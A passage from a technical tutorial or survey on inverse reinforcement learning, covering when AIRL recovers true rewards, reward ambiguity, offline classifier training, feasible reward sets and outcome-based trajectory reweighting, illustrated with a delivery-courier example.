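The data constrain rewards even less on transitions that never happen. As Skalse and colleagues note, any reward can be assigned to an impossible transition, or to a transition out of a state that no policy can reach, without affecting behaviour. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend identifiability results to continuous states and actions, where a reward can also change freely on any *null set*, a set of transitions with total probability zero. They prove that for rewards linear in known features, the squared error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n with n expert trajectories.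 But their error measure ignores any change in the reward that does not change the policy, so the theorem does not show that more trajectories reduce the ambiguities above.

For an action that the expert could have taken but never did, the data give only an upper limit on the soft advantage. If couriers pass a junction 1,000 times and never turn left, the probability of a left turn is very likely below 0.3%, which puts its soft advantage below about −5.8. With no lower limit, the turn could be unattractive or catastrophic. For a junction that no courier visited, the data give no upper limit either.

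### When AIRL recovers the true reward

Fu and colleagues proved that AIRL can nevertheless find the true reward up to a constant. Their final discriminator has the score f = g + γh(s′) − h(s), where g should capture the reward and h the value. In Kang's careful restatement, the theorem needs four conditions:

1. The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
2. The dynamics are deterministic, so each action in a state has a single possible next state.
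3. The transitions cover every state and link all of them together, in a sense explained below.
4. Training reaches an exact equilibrium, where f equals the soft advantage on every possible transition.

The equilibrium condition then says

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Let Δ = h − V and δ = g − r be the errors in the two networks. Rearranging gives γΔ(s′) = Δ(s) − δ(s). The right-hand side doesn't depend on where the courier goes next, so Δ must be the same at every state she can reach from s. If the states are all linked, Δ is one constant c everywhere, and δ is then (1 − γ)c. With γ = 0.9 and c = 5, every recovered reward is 0.5 too high. This makes no difference in a task that never ends, but it makes finishing early less attractive to an agent that can choose to do so.

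**Linked states.** Two states are linked if some state can reach both in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Fu and colleagues call dynamics *decomposable* if every state is linked to every other. The branching path's dynamics are not decomposable, but they become so if the courier may also wait where she is.

| State | Next states | Next states with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| S | L, R | S, L, R |
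| L | goal | L, goal |
| R | goal | R, goal |
| Goal | goal | goal |

Without waiting, S links L to R, but nothing links either of them to the goal, and no step leads to S. Adding 5 to the reward for being at L and at R therefore changes no choice in the log, because every route passes through exactly one of them. But if the city then opens a direct road from S to the goal, that 5 determines whether anyone uses it. Waiting connects the whole map, since a courier who waits at L shows how pleasant L is compared with moving on. Fu and colleagues give adding such self-transitions as one way to satisfy the condition.

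Many sensible descriptions of a state fail to link all the states. If the state includes a clock that advances at every step, every state that the courier can reach from 5:00 shows 5:01. States with different times are then never linked, so each minute has its own free constant. If the state records the entire history, as when a text grows word by word, each state has only one predecessor, and only states with the same predecessor are linked. Adding 1 to the reward of any state and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of each of its successors then changes no choice, so the state-only restriction removes very little ambiguity.

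**State-only rewards.** If g may depend on the action, every reward in the shaping family fits the data again. But restricting g to the state causes a different error when the true reward depends on the action. On the branching path, the true rewards for going left and right differ only by a penalty of 0.2 on the right-hand road. A state-only g can't represent this penalty, so it has to assign L a higher reward than R. Rewards of 1.22 at L and 1 at R give values of 1.1 for going left and 0.9 for going right, which reproduce the observed choices exactly. If the two roads swap destinations, the courier still prefers left, by 0.9 to 0.7, but the fitted reward predicts that she will prefer right.

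Folding the last transition into the state doesn't solve the problem either, although it makes any r(s, a, s′) a function of the larger state. Two of these larger states share a predecessor only if their last transitions began at the same junction. They therefore form a separate linked group for each junction, and the reward again has one free number per junction.

**Deterministic dynamics.** When outcomes depend on chance, f varies with s′ but the soft advantage doesn't. Kang describes later variants of AIRL that remove this mismatch by replacing h(s′) with its predicted average, but the reward can still be ambiguous. Suppose one action in a state leads to B for certain, and another leads to A or C with equal probability. An error Δ of −1 at A, 0 at B and 1 at C averages zero under both actions, so it doesn't affect the choices made in that state, even though A, B and C are all linked. Fu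 and colleagues state a more general theorem in which linked states are enough under any dynamics, but its proof infers equal values at each next state from equal averages, which is valid only when the dynamics are deterministic.

When transitions are stochastic, recovering the reward requires what Kang calls *completeness*, which means that only a constant Δ has the same average under every action in each state. This condition may well hold. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in small worlds with 16 states, four actions and random transition probabilities, and the state-only version recovered the true reward. Comparing the four actions gives three equations per state, or 48 equations in total for 16 unknown errors, so a non-constant Δ would have to satisfy many unrelated equations at once.

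**Exact equilibrium.** If the policy hasn't matched the expert, f also includes the difference in how often the two visit each state. Under the other three conditions, g absorbs all of this difference because it depends only on the state. A dull junction then gets a higher reward just because the expert passes it more often than the policy does.

### The dispute over decomposability

Several researchers have reported that AIRL's rewards transfer poorly, and some blame an idealised decomposability condition. Two related papers from 2024 defend the method by proposing a different condition. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) average the transition probabilities over the expert's actions to get a state-to-state transition matrix P. They require P − I to have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states and I is the identity matrix, and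 consider this very feasible in practice.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call decomposability overly restrictive and their rank condition necessary and sufficient. They argue that large environments almost always satisfy this condition. They treat the unknown rows of P as draws from a flat Dirichlet distribution, in which every set of probabilities is equally likely. Under this assumption, they prove that exactly one singular value of P − I is zero and that the others approach 1 as the number of states grows. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave results consistent with this.

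The rank condition is the wrong test, even if the mathematics of the random matrices is correct. On a one-way ring road with three junctions and a single exit from each, P − I has rank 2, as required. But the driver never makes a choice, so every possible reward fits the data.

The condition isn't necessary either. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where states 1 and 3 are absorbing and state 2 leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probability one third each. The rank is 1, and the paper concludes that AIRL cannot recover the reward. That is correct if chance picks the next state. But if the expert has three actions, one for each destination, and uses them equally often, P is the same matrix, yet the recovery theorem applies and the reward is determined up to a constant. P averages over actions, so it loses the comparisons between them, which are the only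 information in a log of choices.

The flat prior also describes most environments poorly. It gives every state a direct route to every other, whereas a junction in a large town leads to only three or four neighbouring junctions. The paper extends its proof to cover a limited number of obstacles, but in its maze simulations the singular values move further from 1 as the barriers widen.

Both papers recommend recovering the reward with PPO and training the new policy with soft actor-critic, but for different reasons. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives an extra term in the reward from soft actor-critic's entropy bonus, which ties the reward to the old policy. The derivation assumes an expert who maximises the ordinary return and a learner who also values entropy. If the expert is soft-optimal too, the term disappears, so the contamination comes from a wrong model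 of the expert. The random-matrix paper's reason is that algorithms that learn from another policy's data have higher variance.

Neither paper questions the assumption that the true reward is state-only, which is probably the harder one to accept. Couriers dislike particular turns as well as particular places, so their rewards depend on actions too. The *AIRL* page in the documentation for econirl, a software package for these models, describes the recovery claim as narrow and directs users with action-dependent rewards to other estimators. Its test uses a state-only reward, with 16 states, four actions and 24,000 observations, and AIRL recovered that reward with a normalised error of about 0.10.

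### Anchor actions

Econometricians usually remove the ambiguity by declaring the reward of one action in each state, the *anchor action*. In John Rust's classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. Write a₀ for the anchor. Its choice probability gives an equation for V with no other unknown reward in it:

V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γE[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀|s).

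The equation has a single solution. Once V is known, r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)] gives every other reward. On the branching path, suppose the analyst knows that the right turn has reward −0.2 and both final steps have reward 1. Couriers turn right 45% of the time, so V(S) = −0.2 + 0.9 − log 0.45 = 1.50. The reward for turning left is then log 0.55 + 1.50 − 0.9 = 0, which is correct. The method does not require the reward to depend only on the state, and Kang notes that in deterministic environments it works equally well on the soft advantage that AIRL supplies.

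A model with an anchor can still fit any behaviour, which is why Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction. But the model's predictions for a changed environment do depend on the anchor. If an analyst sets the reward for the step from L to the goal to −1, the model will fit the log perfectly and recover exactly the shaped rewards in the earlier table, including the 1.8.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) generalises the idea by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. If this policy always takes one action, that action is the anchor. If it chooses uniformly and the average is set to zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero. This second choice rules out a place that is unpleasant whatever the courier does there, such as a street outside a school. Hao and colleagues state explicitly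 that the reward they transfer is defined only after someone has fixed a normalisation.

### More than one environment

Data from a second environment can replace the declared reward. Suppose a second log covers the weeks when the left-hand road was a dead end. Couriers turned right 67% of the time, so right was better by 0.7. In the first log, left was better by 0.2. The reward for turning left and everything about the right-hand route are the same in both logs, so adding the two differences leaves only the change in destination, 0.9 × (V(L) − V(dead end)) = 0.9, and L is worth 1 more than the dead end. Under the shaped reward L would be worth 1 less, so the second log rules out the shaped reward.

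Cao and colleagues prove the general result that if an expert with the same reward acts in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this setting, with two experts who share a reward but face different dynamics. A deadline can sometimes make the reward identifiable too. On the last step of a shift, the courier has no future rewards to consider, so their preferences between actions reflect immediate rewards alone. If the reward doesn't change with time, comparing these choices with earlier ones in the same place helps to separate reward from value. Cao and colleagues also give exact conditions for this.

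Two environments can differ without being "sufficiently different". Closing a bridge on the far side of town, for instance, may reveal nothing about the branch at S. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the requirement in terms of potentials. The reward stays ambiguous if each environment has a non-trivial potential such that the two shaping terms are equal for every state and action, because adding that common term changes neither policy. In the example above, the two logs still don't show how the value of the right-hand route divides between the turn and the final step, because that route was the same in both.

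The method also assumes that the reward and the expert's degree of randomness stay the same. The people who drive through the roadworks may have different tastes from those who drove before. Any such difference will look like information about L.

### Choosing the environments

When an analyst can choose where to observe the expert, a few well-chosen environments may be enough to tell rewards apart. The algorithm in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first collects demonstrations in each environment on a fixed list, in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it picks the environment that would reveal the most about what is still uncertain.

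The algorithm computes how strongly the expert's policy in each environment would respond to a small change in the reward. Demonstrations from an environment cannot reveal a change that has no effect on the policy there. The two sources of such changes are reward shaping and unreachable states. The algorithm favours environments where the policy responds strongly to changes that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

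After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward falls roughly as 1/n, even in the worst environment on the list, and this rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. In an environment outside the list, some error may remain however many rounds are run.

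The guarantees assume a reward that is linear in known features and an expert whose temperature the learner knows, though a wrong temperature only adds an error proportional to how suboptimal it makes the expert appear. The need for access to the expert is a greater limitation. A robotics laboratory can change an object's friction and ask for another demonstration, but someone with last year's delivery log cannot. At most, that person could use the same calculation to decide which additional log would be worth buying.

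### Reporting the feasible set

The remaining option is to keep all the rewards that fit. This *feasible set* consists of every

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

with one member for each function v. Skalse and colleagues recommend describing the ambiguity in this way instead of adding assumptions until only one reward survives. They then ask whether the intended use can tolerate it. Choosing a policy for the same environment can, since every member of the set gives the same policy. They also prove that ambiguity is inherited: if a quantity such as the soft advantage is too ambiguous for some purpose, nothing computed from it alone will be any better.

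An analyst can use the set to find which assumption a prediction about a changed environment depends on. In the dead-end example, the advantage of left over right after the roadworks is 0.2 − 0.9v(L), where v(L) is the value of being at L and the dead end is worth 0. Couriers will therefore mostly turn right under every reward in the set with v(L) above 0.22. Because L is one step from a completed delivery, an analyst could defend the assumption that v(L) exceeds 0.22 without knowing the true reward of any step.

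However, the set often does not determine the reward for a single step. Without limits on v, an analyst can give the turn from S to L any reward, positive or negative, and still reproduce every choice in the log.

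## What the classifier learns when no new trajectories can be collected

AIRL's negative examples come from the current policy, which changes every round, so a fixed dataset can't supply them. Kang therefore calls AIRL fundamentally an online method, and *BiCQL-ML* (2025), which proposes an offline alternative, describes it as incompatible with purely offline data. Training the policy offline is easier than training the classifier. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers had already studied how to optimise a given reward offline, but had no offline way to train the classifier.

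### Recorded transitions as negatives

The obvious shortcut is to use other people's recorded transitions as the negatives. Suppose the positive set comes from an expert with policy π_E, and the negative set comes from drivers who follow a known behaviour policy b. The discriminator is AIRL's, with b in place of the current policy:

D = exp f / (exp f + b(a|s)).

Let d_E(s, a) and d_b(s, a) be how often a state-action pair occurs in the two sets. The probability of the next state cancels as before, so the ideal log-odds are

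log d_E(s, a) − log d_b(s, a) = log [π_E(a|s) / b(a|s)] + log [d_E(s) / d_b(s)].

The discriminator's own log-odds are f − log b(a|s). Setting the two equal gives

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log [d_E(s) / d_b(s)].

The first term is the soft advantage. The second is a bonus for visiting states the expert visits. In online AIRL, this bonus vanishes as the policy comes to match the expert. Offline, the classifier's negative examples are fixed, so longer training does not remove the bonus, and a larger dataset only makes the estimate of it more precise.

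If the expert passes a junction four times as often as the drivers in the dataset do, every action there gains log 4, or 1.39. This leaves the ranking of actions at that junction unchanged but affects any plan that could pass through it. On the branching path from the previous section, experts turn left to L 55% of the time. Suppose the other drivers do so on 13.75% of their routes. Actions at L then gain 1.39 and those at R lose 0.65. A soft-optimal agent that plans with f at γ = 0.9 turns left 88% of the time, whereas potential shaping would have left the figure at 55%.

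The bonus is potential shaping only if some potential Φ satisfies γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = log [d_E(s) / d_b(s)] for every action. This requires the expected potential of the next state to be the same whatever the agent does, which is possible in special cases, such as a constant bonus, but not in general. Restricting AIRL's reward network g to the state doesn't exclude the bonus, because the bonus depends only on the state and g can represent all of it.

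Rawat and Rust raise a related objection to GAIL. Occupancies depend on the dynamics, so a reward built from them is specific to the training environment. The reward learned here has the same problem. If a bridge closes, an expert would pass different junctions, but the stored bonus of 1.39 would stay in the same place.

When the actions are few enough to enumerate, the bonus is easy to remove. The expert's probabilities add up to 1, so the bonus equals log Σ_a exp f(s, a), and subtracting it from f(s, a) leaves log π_E. But behaviour cloning on the expert's data would have given the same result without any negative examples.

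### A learned policy inside the discriminator

A further mismatch arises if the discriminator contains the learner's current policy π while the negatives still come from b. Its log-odds are then f − log π(a|s), and the ideal score becomes

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log [d_E(s) / d_b(s)] + log [π(a|s) / b(a|s)].

The new term depends on the action, so it also distorts comparisons between actions in the same state. Suppose the expert goes left 80% of the time, the drivers in the dataset go left 50% of the time, and the learner has already matched the expert. The value of f for left should exceed its value for right by log 4, or 1.39, but the difference is 2.77. An agent trained on f and facing only this choice would go left 94% of the time.

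Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, use this combination, with negatives from a replay buffer, which stores the learner's past transitions. They also derive what a policy needs in order to learn from such a classifier. With KL standing for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another,

KL(d_π ‖ d_E) = −E_π[log (d_E / d_b)] + KL(d_π ‖ d_b).

To match the expert, a policy should therefore maximise the average log-odds minus a penalty for departing from the stored data. Without the penalty, the best policy would spend as much time as possible wherever the ratio is highest. Hoshino and colleagues include a version of this penalty and note that an earlier imitation method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, omits the correction needed for reusing old data.

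This fixes the policy's objective, but the score f still contains all three terms. That probably does less harm in OPIRL than it would offline, because OPIRL keeps adding fresh transitions to its buffer as the policy changes, while an offline log stays fixed.

### Good steps among the negatives

Another approach trains an ordinary classifier once and uses its score as the reward, instead of using AIRL's formula. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) does this with expert demonstrations and a larger set of unlabelled trajectories of mixed quality. Some of the unlabelled behaviour is good, so labelling all of it negative teaches the classifier to penalise good steps. A flexible network can also memorise the data and give 1 to every expert state and 0 to everything else.

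*Positive-unlabelled learning* corrects for the good steps. Suppose a share η of the unlabelled states are successes that look like the expert's. The loss on the failures is then the loss on all the unlabelled states minus the part that comes from successes, which the expert's data can estimate:

(1 − η) E_fail[−log(1 − D)] = E_unlabelled[−log(1 − D)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − D)].

Adding η E_expert[−log D] completes the loss without requiring anyone to label failures. The ideal score for a state is η times the ratio of its frequency in the expert's data to its frequency in the unlabelled data. With η = 0.5, a state twice as common in the expert's data scores 1, and an equally common state scores 0.5. An ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers from each set would ideally give 0.67 and 0.5. Both scores rise with the same ratio, so the correction doesn't change how an ideal classifier ranks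 states. Any benefit must come from the different scale or better behaviour on limited data.

The method needs a value for η, and it assumes that unlabelled successes resemble the expert's. Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 throughout, although only about a quarter of their robot-arm episodes succeeded. They also test another safeguard that discourages the classifier from telling expert and unlabelled episodes apart by their first ten observations. Nothing meaningful has happened by then, so any difference is irrelevant to the task.

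The classifier sees states but not actions. Without the positive-unlabelled correction, its ideal log-odds are log [d_E(s) / d_U(s)], where d_U(s) is the frequency of state s in the unlabelled data. This is the bonus from the derivation above, without the soft advantage. It can still help train a policy, since visiting the states the expert visits is often sensible, but it doesn't measure what the expert values.

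### Reconstructing the missing negatives

The remaining adversarial options try to produce the negatives that the current policy would have generated. One is to reweight the recorded transitions:

E_π[log(1 − D)] = E_b[(d_π / d_b) log(1 − D)].

A transition that the current policy would make three times as often as the drivers in the dataset did gets a weight of three in the loss. This requires the data to contain every transition the policy would make, and a good estimate of the ratio between the two frequencies.

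Weighting a trajectory by the product of its action-probability ratios is correct in principle but extremely noisy. If the policy is twice as likely as the recorded drivers to take each of 20 actions, the weight exceeds one million. Kang notes that the variance can grow exponentially with the horizon.

A classifier can estimate the ratio directly through its odds, C/(1 − C). *DexDICE* (2026) does this for two kinds of expert data, each compared with unlabelled data. The ratio is harder to estimate for the current policy because there is no sample from it. Jarboui and Perchet therefore train a classifier recursively. At each recorded step, they draw the next action from the current policy and use the classifier's estimate at the next state to weight the loss at the present one. The classifier gradually learns which states the policy would reach, much as value learning passes information about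 later rewards back to earlier states.

*BiCQL-ML* warns that such ratios become unreliable for state-action pairs outside the data. The evidence that they help is also mixed. Kang cites 2022 work by Li and colleagues, which found that differences in architecture and regularisation could entirely explain the gains of off-policy corrections over a strong behaviour-cloning baseline.

The other option is to fit a model P̂ of the dynamics and run the policy inside it. The model has to be accurate wherever the policy goes, including places the recorded drivers seldom went. Errors accumulate along a simulated route, so Jarboui and Perchet limit these rollouts to at most ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the total discounted weight, but with γ = 0.99 they carry less than 10%. To reach later parts of a trajectory, Jarboui and Perchet start the rollouts from recorded states,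 reweighted by the classifier's estimates.

Simulated negatives have another problem if the discriminator sees the next state. The positives come from the real dynamics P and the negatives from P̂, so the probabilities of the next state no longer cancel, and the ideal log-odds gain

log [P(s′|s, a) / P̂(s′|s, a)].

If an outcome has probability 0.9 in reality and 0.6 in the model, the transition's recovered reward rises by ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.41 regardless of what the expert wanted, so the classifier is partly detecting model errors. Hiding s′ from the classifier removes this term, but a poor model will still produce states with the wrong frequencies.

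Jarboui and Perchet combine recorded transitions, samples from a generator trained with their classifier, and model rollouts. When they removed each source in turn on one simulated task, removing the recorded transitions did the least harm. They attribute this to the recorded transitions not adapting to the current policy.

### Estimators without an adversary

If log π_E already explains the expert's choices, there is no need for a classifier that compares experts with anyone else. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) builds its method, GenPQR, on this. It first estimates û(s, a), the logarithm of the probability of each recorded action, using any method that predicts actions from states. The analyst then fixes the average reward g(s) in each state under a reference policy μ, the same normalisation that Hao and colleagues use. The rest is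 ordinary regression:

1. Start with Q = 0.
2. For each recorded transition, compute û(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ_a′ μ(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′).
3. Fit a new Q that predicts these numbers from s and a, and repeat from step 2.
4. Return r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

This procedure requires no new trajectories. If someone has already trained AIRL, GenPQR can start from the learned policy and ignore the learned reward. The method assumes that the expert is soft-optimal. If the expert isn't, the calculation still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the one the expert was following.

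Other estimators fit Q and the reward together. IQ-Learn, which Kang describes in detail, solves for Q and defines the reward as Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]. Apart from a regularisation penalty, its objective is the ordinary likelihood of the expert's actions. The penalty selects one reward from the shaping family, but the data do not support that reward over the others in the family.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles continuous actions with a diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. The policy learns how an action's log-probability changes with small changes to the action. For a soft-optimal expert, this gradient is the gradient of Q, up to a known scale and a correction for the reference policy. Matching Q's gradient to it determines Q except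 for an offset in each state. A later stage estimates the offset, which acts as a normalisation, and a final stage calculates the reward.

Methods that fit the Bellman equation directly can learn biased values. The equation uses the average of V(s′), but a log usually contains only one next state for each visit to a state and action. Squaring the gap between Q(s, a) and r + γV(s′) therefore adds γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the loss. Suppose V is 3 if the customer answers the door, which happens with probability 0.6, and 1 otherwise. At γ = 0.9, even the correct Q has an average squared error of 0.78. A learner can reduce this error by moving the two values of V closer together than they should be, and more data won't prevent that. Two independent next states for the same state and action would remove the bias, but offline data rarely include them. The method Kang recommends estimates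 the conditional mean and uses it to correct the loss. It also applies the Bellman equation only to anchor actions, because the likelihood of the recorded choices determines the other differences in Q.

### How estimation errors reach the reward

Online AIRL can compute its own policy's action probabilities exactly, but an offline version usually has to estimate the behavior policy b. Using the estimate b̂ in the discriminator adds log (b̂ / b) to f. If the true probability of an action is 10% and the estimate is 20%, f is too high by log 2, or about 0.69, for that action.

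Errors in estimated probabilities matter most for rare actions because the reward depends on the logarithms of those probabilities. Estimating 51% instead of 50% changes the logarithm by 0.02, while estimating 2% instead of 1% changes it by 0.69. This makes it hard to recover rewards for bad actions from good experts, who seldom take them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests keeping the estimated probabilities away from zero, which makes the result more stable but limits how bad a rare action can appear.

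Errors also spread from one state to another through the value function. If GenPQR solves for Q perfectly and the data match its reference policy exactly, its theorem bounds the average reward error by 1/(1 − γ) times the average error in û, which is a factor of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Poor coverage increases this factor. At γ = 0.9, it rises from 10 to 38 if the reference policy takes some action four times as often as the expert and the data otherwise match the reference policy. These factors are upper limits, but they are a good reason to choose an anchor action that the expert takes often.

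An error in the dynamics model is different because the fitted reward compensates for it. Suppose a street leads to a clear junction worth 3 with probability 0.9 and to a jam worth 1 otherwise, but the model puts the probability of the jam at 0.3. The model then undervalues the next junction by 0.4 on average. With γ = 0.9, the fitted reward for the street has to be 0.36 too high to explain why couriers still use it, even if the values of the two junctions are correct. For offline maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, a method by Zeng and colleagues, Kang reports a bound on the squared reward error. One part of the bound shrinks as the dataset grows, and the other depends on the error in the dynamics model. The proof needs strong linearity assumptions and doesn't directly cover neural networks.

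### Coverage and the offline feasible set

Some gaps in the data would remain even with unlimited recorded trajectories. A dataset *covers* a policy if every state and action the policy would visit has some chance of appearing in it. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies what is still possible without full coverage. It uses one dataset from a deterministic, strictly optimal expert and another from a behaviour policy that, in each state the expert visits, sometimes takes the expert's action.

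A reward is feasible if the expert's policy earns the highest possible return under it from the start of the episode. This definition ignores states the expert never reaches, but checking whether a reward meets it still requires knowing where every alternative action leads. The data don't show this for actions that nobody took, so the exact feasible set cannot be learned offline without full coverage.

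Lazzati and colleagues bound the feasible reward set with two sets that can be learned. The inner, or *sub-feasible*, set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every model of the dynamics that agrees with the data. The outer, or *super-feasible*, set contains the rewards that do so under at least one such model. They prove that these are the tightest learnable bounds.

Suppose an expert courier turns left, which earns 0, and then makes a delivery that earns 1 and ends the shift. The data contain no right turns. Under some candidate reward, turning right earns −0.2 and leads to one more step. If no possible next step earns more than 1.2, turning left is optimal wherever the right turn leads, so the candidate belongs to the inner set. If some step in town earns 2, the right turn might lead there and be worth 1.8, so the candidate is not in the inner set. It is still in the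 outer set, because the right turn might instead lead to a step that earns nothing, and turning left would then be optimal.

Data from the expert alone give a much weaker result. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward in the inner set must then give the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative. This is because an untried action might lead to the same place as the expert's, in which case its reward must not be higher. So no reward that is guaranteed to be feasible can represent accepting a lower immediate reward for a later gain, such as taking a slow lane to reach a fast road. Such rewards become possible again if the data show that the alternative leads somewhere different. The imperfect drivers in the log are useful because their trajectories show where actions the expert rejected lead.

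*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not require an optimal expert. It fits a single reward and value function to datasets from several demonstrators and penalises violations of the constraints that define a feasible reward.

### Pessimism about unseen transitions

With limited data, transition probabilities are uncertain even for recorded state-action pairs. Treating the estimates as exact could put an infeasible reward in the inner set. PIRLO, an algorithm by Lazzati and colleagues, instead accounts for every model within a confidence region around the estimate. This shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one, so that with high probability the true feasible set lies between them. The guarantee requires more data, especially for long episodes and for parts of the expert's route that the behaviour policy rarely visits. But it lets PIRLO check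 a reward from another method and classify it as feasible, infeasible or undecided.

In offline learning, pessimism more often means lowering the estimated value of actions that the data don't support. *BiCQL-ML* and the method of Zeng and colleagues both do this while fitting a reward. It keeps the learner from overestimating the value of untried actions, but it also affects how the fitted reward explains the expert's choices. If a penalty of 2 already makes an untried turn unattractive, the fitted reward for that turn can be 2 higher than it would be without the penalty. An agent that later plans with this reward but without the penalty may take the turn.

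## Resampling trajectories by outcome

Most of the classifiers described so far need someone to label the expert trajectories. A delivery firm may not know who its best couriers are, but it usually knows which routes finished on time. An analyst can build the positive set from only those routes, or sample them more often than the others. Developers of language models do something similar when they train on reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer. Resampling needs no new trajectories, so it suits a fixed log. But it selects steps by what happened later, which changes what the classifier's scores mean.

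### Weighting rules and effective sample size

The bluntest rule gives every success a weight of 1 and every failure a weight of 0. If outcomes are graded, the analyst can keep the top 10% of returns instead. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, use a smoother rule,

w_i = exp(G_i / α) / Σ_j exp(G_j / α),

where G_i is the return of trajectory i, rescaled so that the worst trajectory in the dataset has 0 and the best has 1. These weights maximise the weighted average return plus α times the entropy of the weights. A small α therefore concentrates the weight on the best trajectories, and a large α spreads it evenly.

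Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group the trajectories into bins by return. They draw a bin with probability proportional to

n / (n + λ) × exp(−(G_max − G_bin) / κ),

and then pick a trajectory from it at random. Here n is the bin's share of the dataset, G_bin is its average return, and G_max is the best return in the data. The exponential favours good bins, and the first factor stops a nearly empty bin from dominating. With λ = 0.01, that factor is 0.91 for a bin with 10% of the trajectories and 0.09 for one with 0.1%. At equal returns, each trajectory in the smaller bin still comes up ten times as often as one in the larger.

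Unequal weights reduce the amount of independent evidence. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of trajectories when all weights are equal. Suppose 10 of the 100 trajectories in a log succeeded. If each success has a weight of 9 and each failure a weight of 1, Σw is 180 and Σw² is 900, so the effective sample size is 180² / 900 = 36.

| Weight of a success relative to a failure | Share of draws that are successes | Effective sample size |
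|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reweighting) | 10% | 100 |
| 9 | 50% | 36 |
| 148 (exponential rule, α = 0.2) | 94% | 11.2 |
| 22,026 (exponential rule, α = 0.1) | almost 100% | 10.0 |
| Successes only | 100% | 10 |

Hong and colleagues use α = 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the learning algorithm. With all-or-nothing outcomes, the exponential rule at these settings is almost equivalent to keeping only the successful trajectories. Their bound on the error of the weighted average return depends on the weights only through Σw², which is the reciprocal of the effective size when the weights sum to 1.

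Even an effective size of 36 overstates the variety of examples available to a classifier. The positive set still contains only ten different successful routes, and drawing one of them nine times adds no new route.

### Value in place of reward

Suppose a single behaviour policy b produced the whole log, and let V(s) be the probability of success from state s under b. This is the undiscounted value of s under b when the only reward is 1 at the end of a successful trajectory.

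Take any transition (s, a, s′). Once the courier has reached s′, her chance of finishing on time is V(s′), whatever she did before. A share V(s′) of the occurrences of this transition therefore lies on successful routes, whereas the share of all routes that succeed is P(success). Per route, the transition is V(s′) / P(success) times as common among the successes as in the whole log. A classifier that compares successes with all the data then has the ideal log-odds

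log V(s′) − log P(success).

If successful routes are longer or shorter than average, the difference in length adds a constant. Comparing successes with failures instead gives log [V(s′) / (1 − V(s′))] minus a constant, which ranks transitions in the same order.

If 60% of routes succeed, a step to a junction with V = 0.9 scores 0.41 and a step to one with V = 0.3 scores −0.69. The formula does not include the action or the previous state, so a courier who is comfortably ahead of schedule earns about 0.41 at every step while she stays ahead, even if she does nothing further to improve her position. The score therefore measures value rather than reward. The outcome cannot provide an independent test of the score, because it defined the positive set.

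AIRL's division into g and h doesn't fix this. If the classifier's log-odds have the form g(s) + h(s′) − h(s), with no discounting, then h = log V fits perfectly with g(s) = log V(s) − log P(success), so the network meant to learn the reward instead learns the log value of the current state, up to a constant.

A better number for a single step is the change in log V. If a potential absorbs log V, the step earns

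log V(s′) − log V(s).

From a state with V = 0.5, moving to a state with V = 0.8 earns +0.47, and moving to one with V = 0.2 earns −0.92. A dispatcher could use these scores to find the turn where a route went wrong. But the intermediate terms cancel when summed over a route, so every successful route from the same start has the same total, −log V(s₀), even if couriers prefer one punctual route to another.

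Treating the successful routes as an expert's demonstrations doesn't recover much more. By Bayes' rule, the actions on those routes follow the policy

π₊(a|s) = b(a|s) Q(s, a) / V(s),

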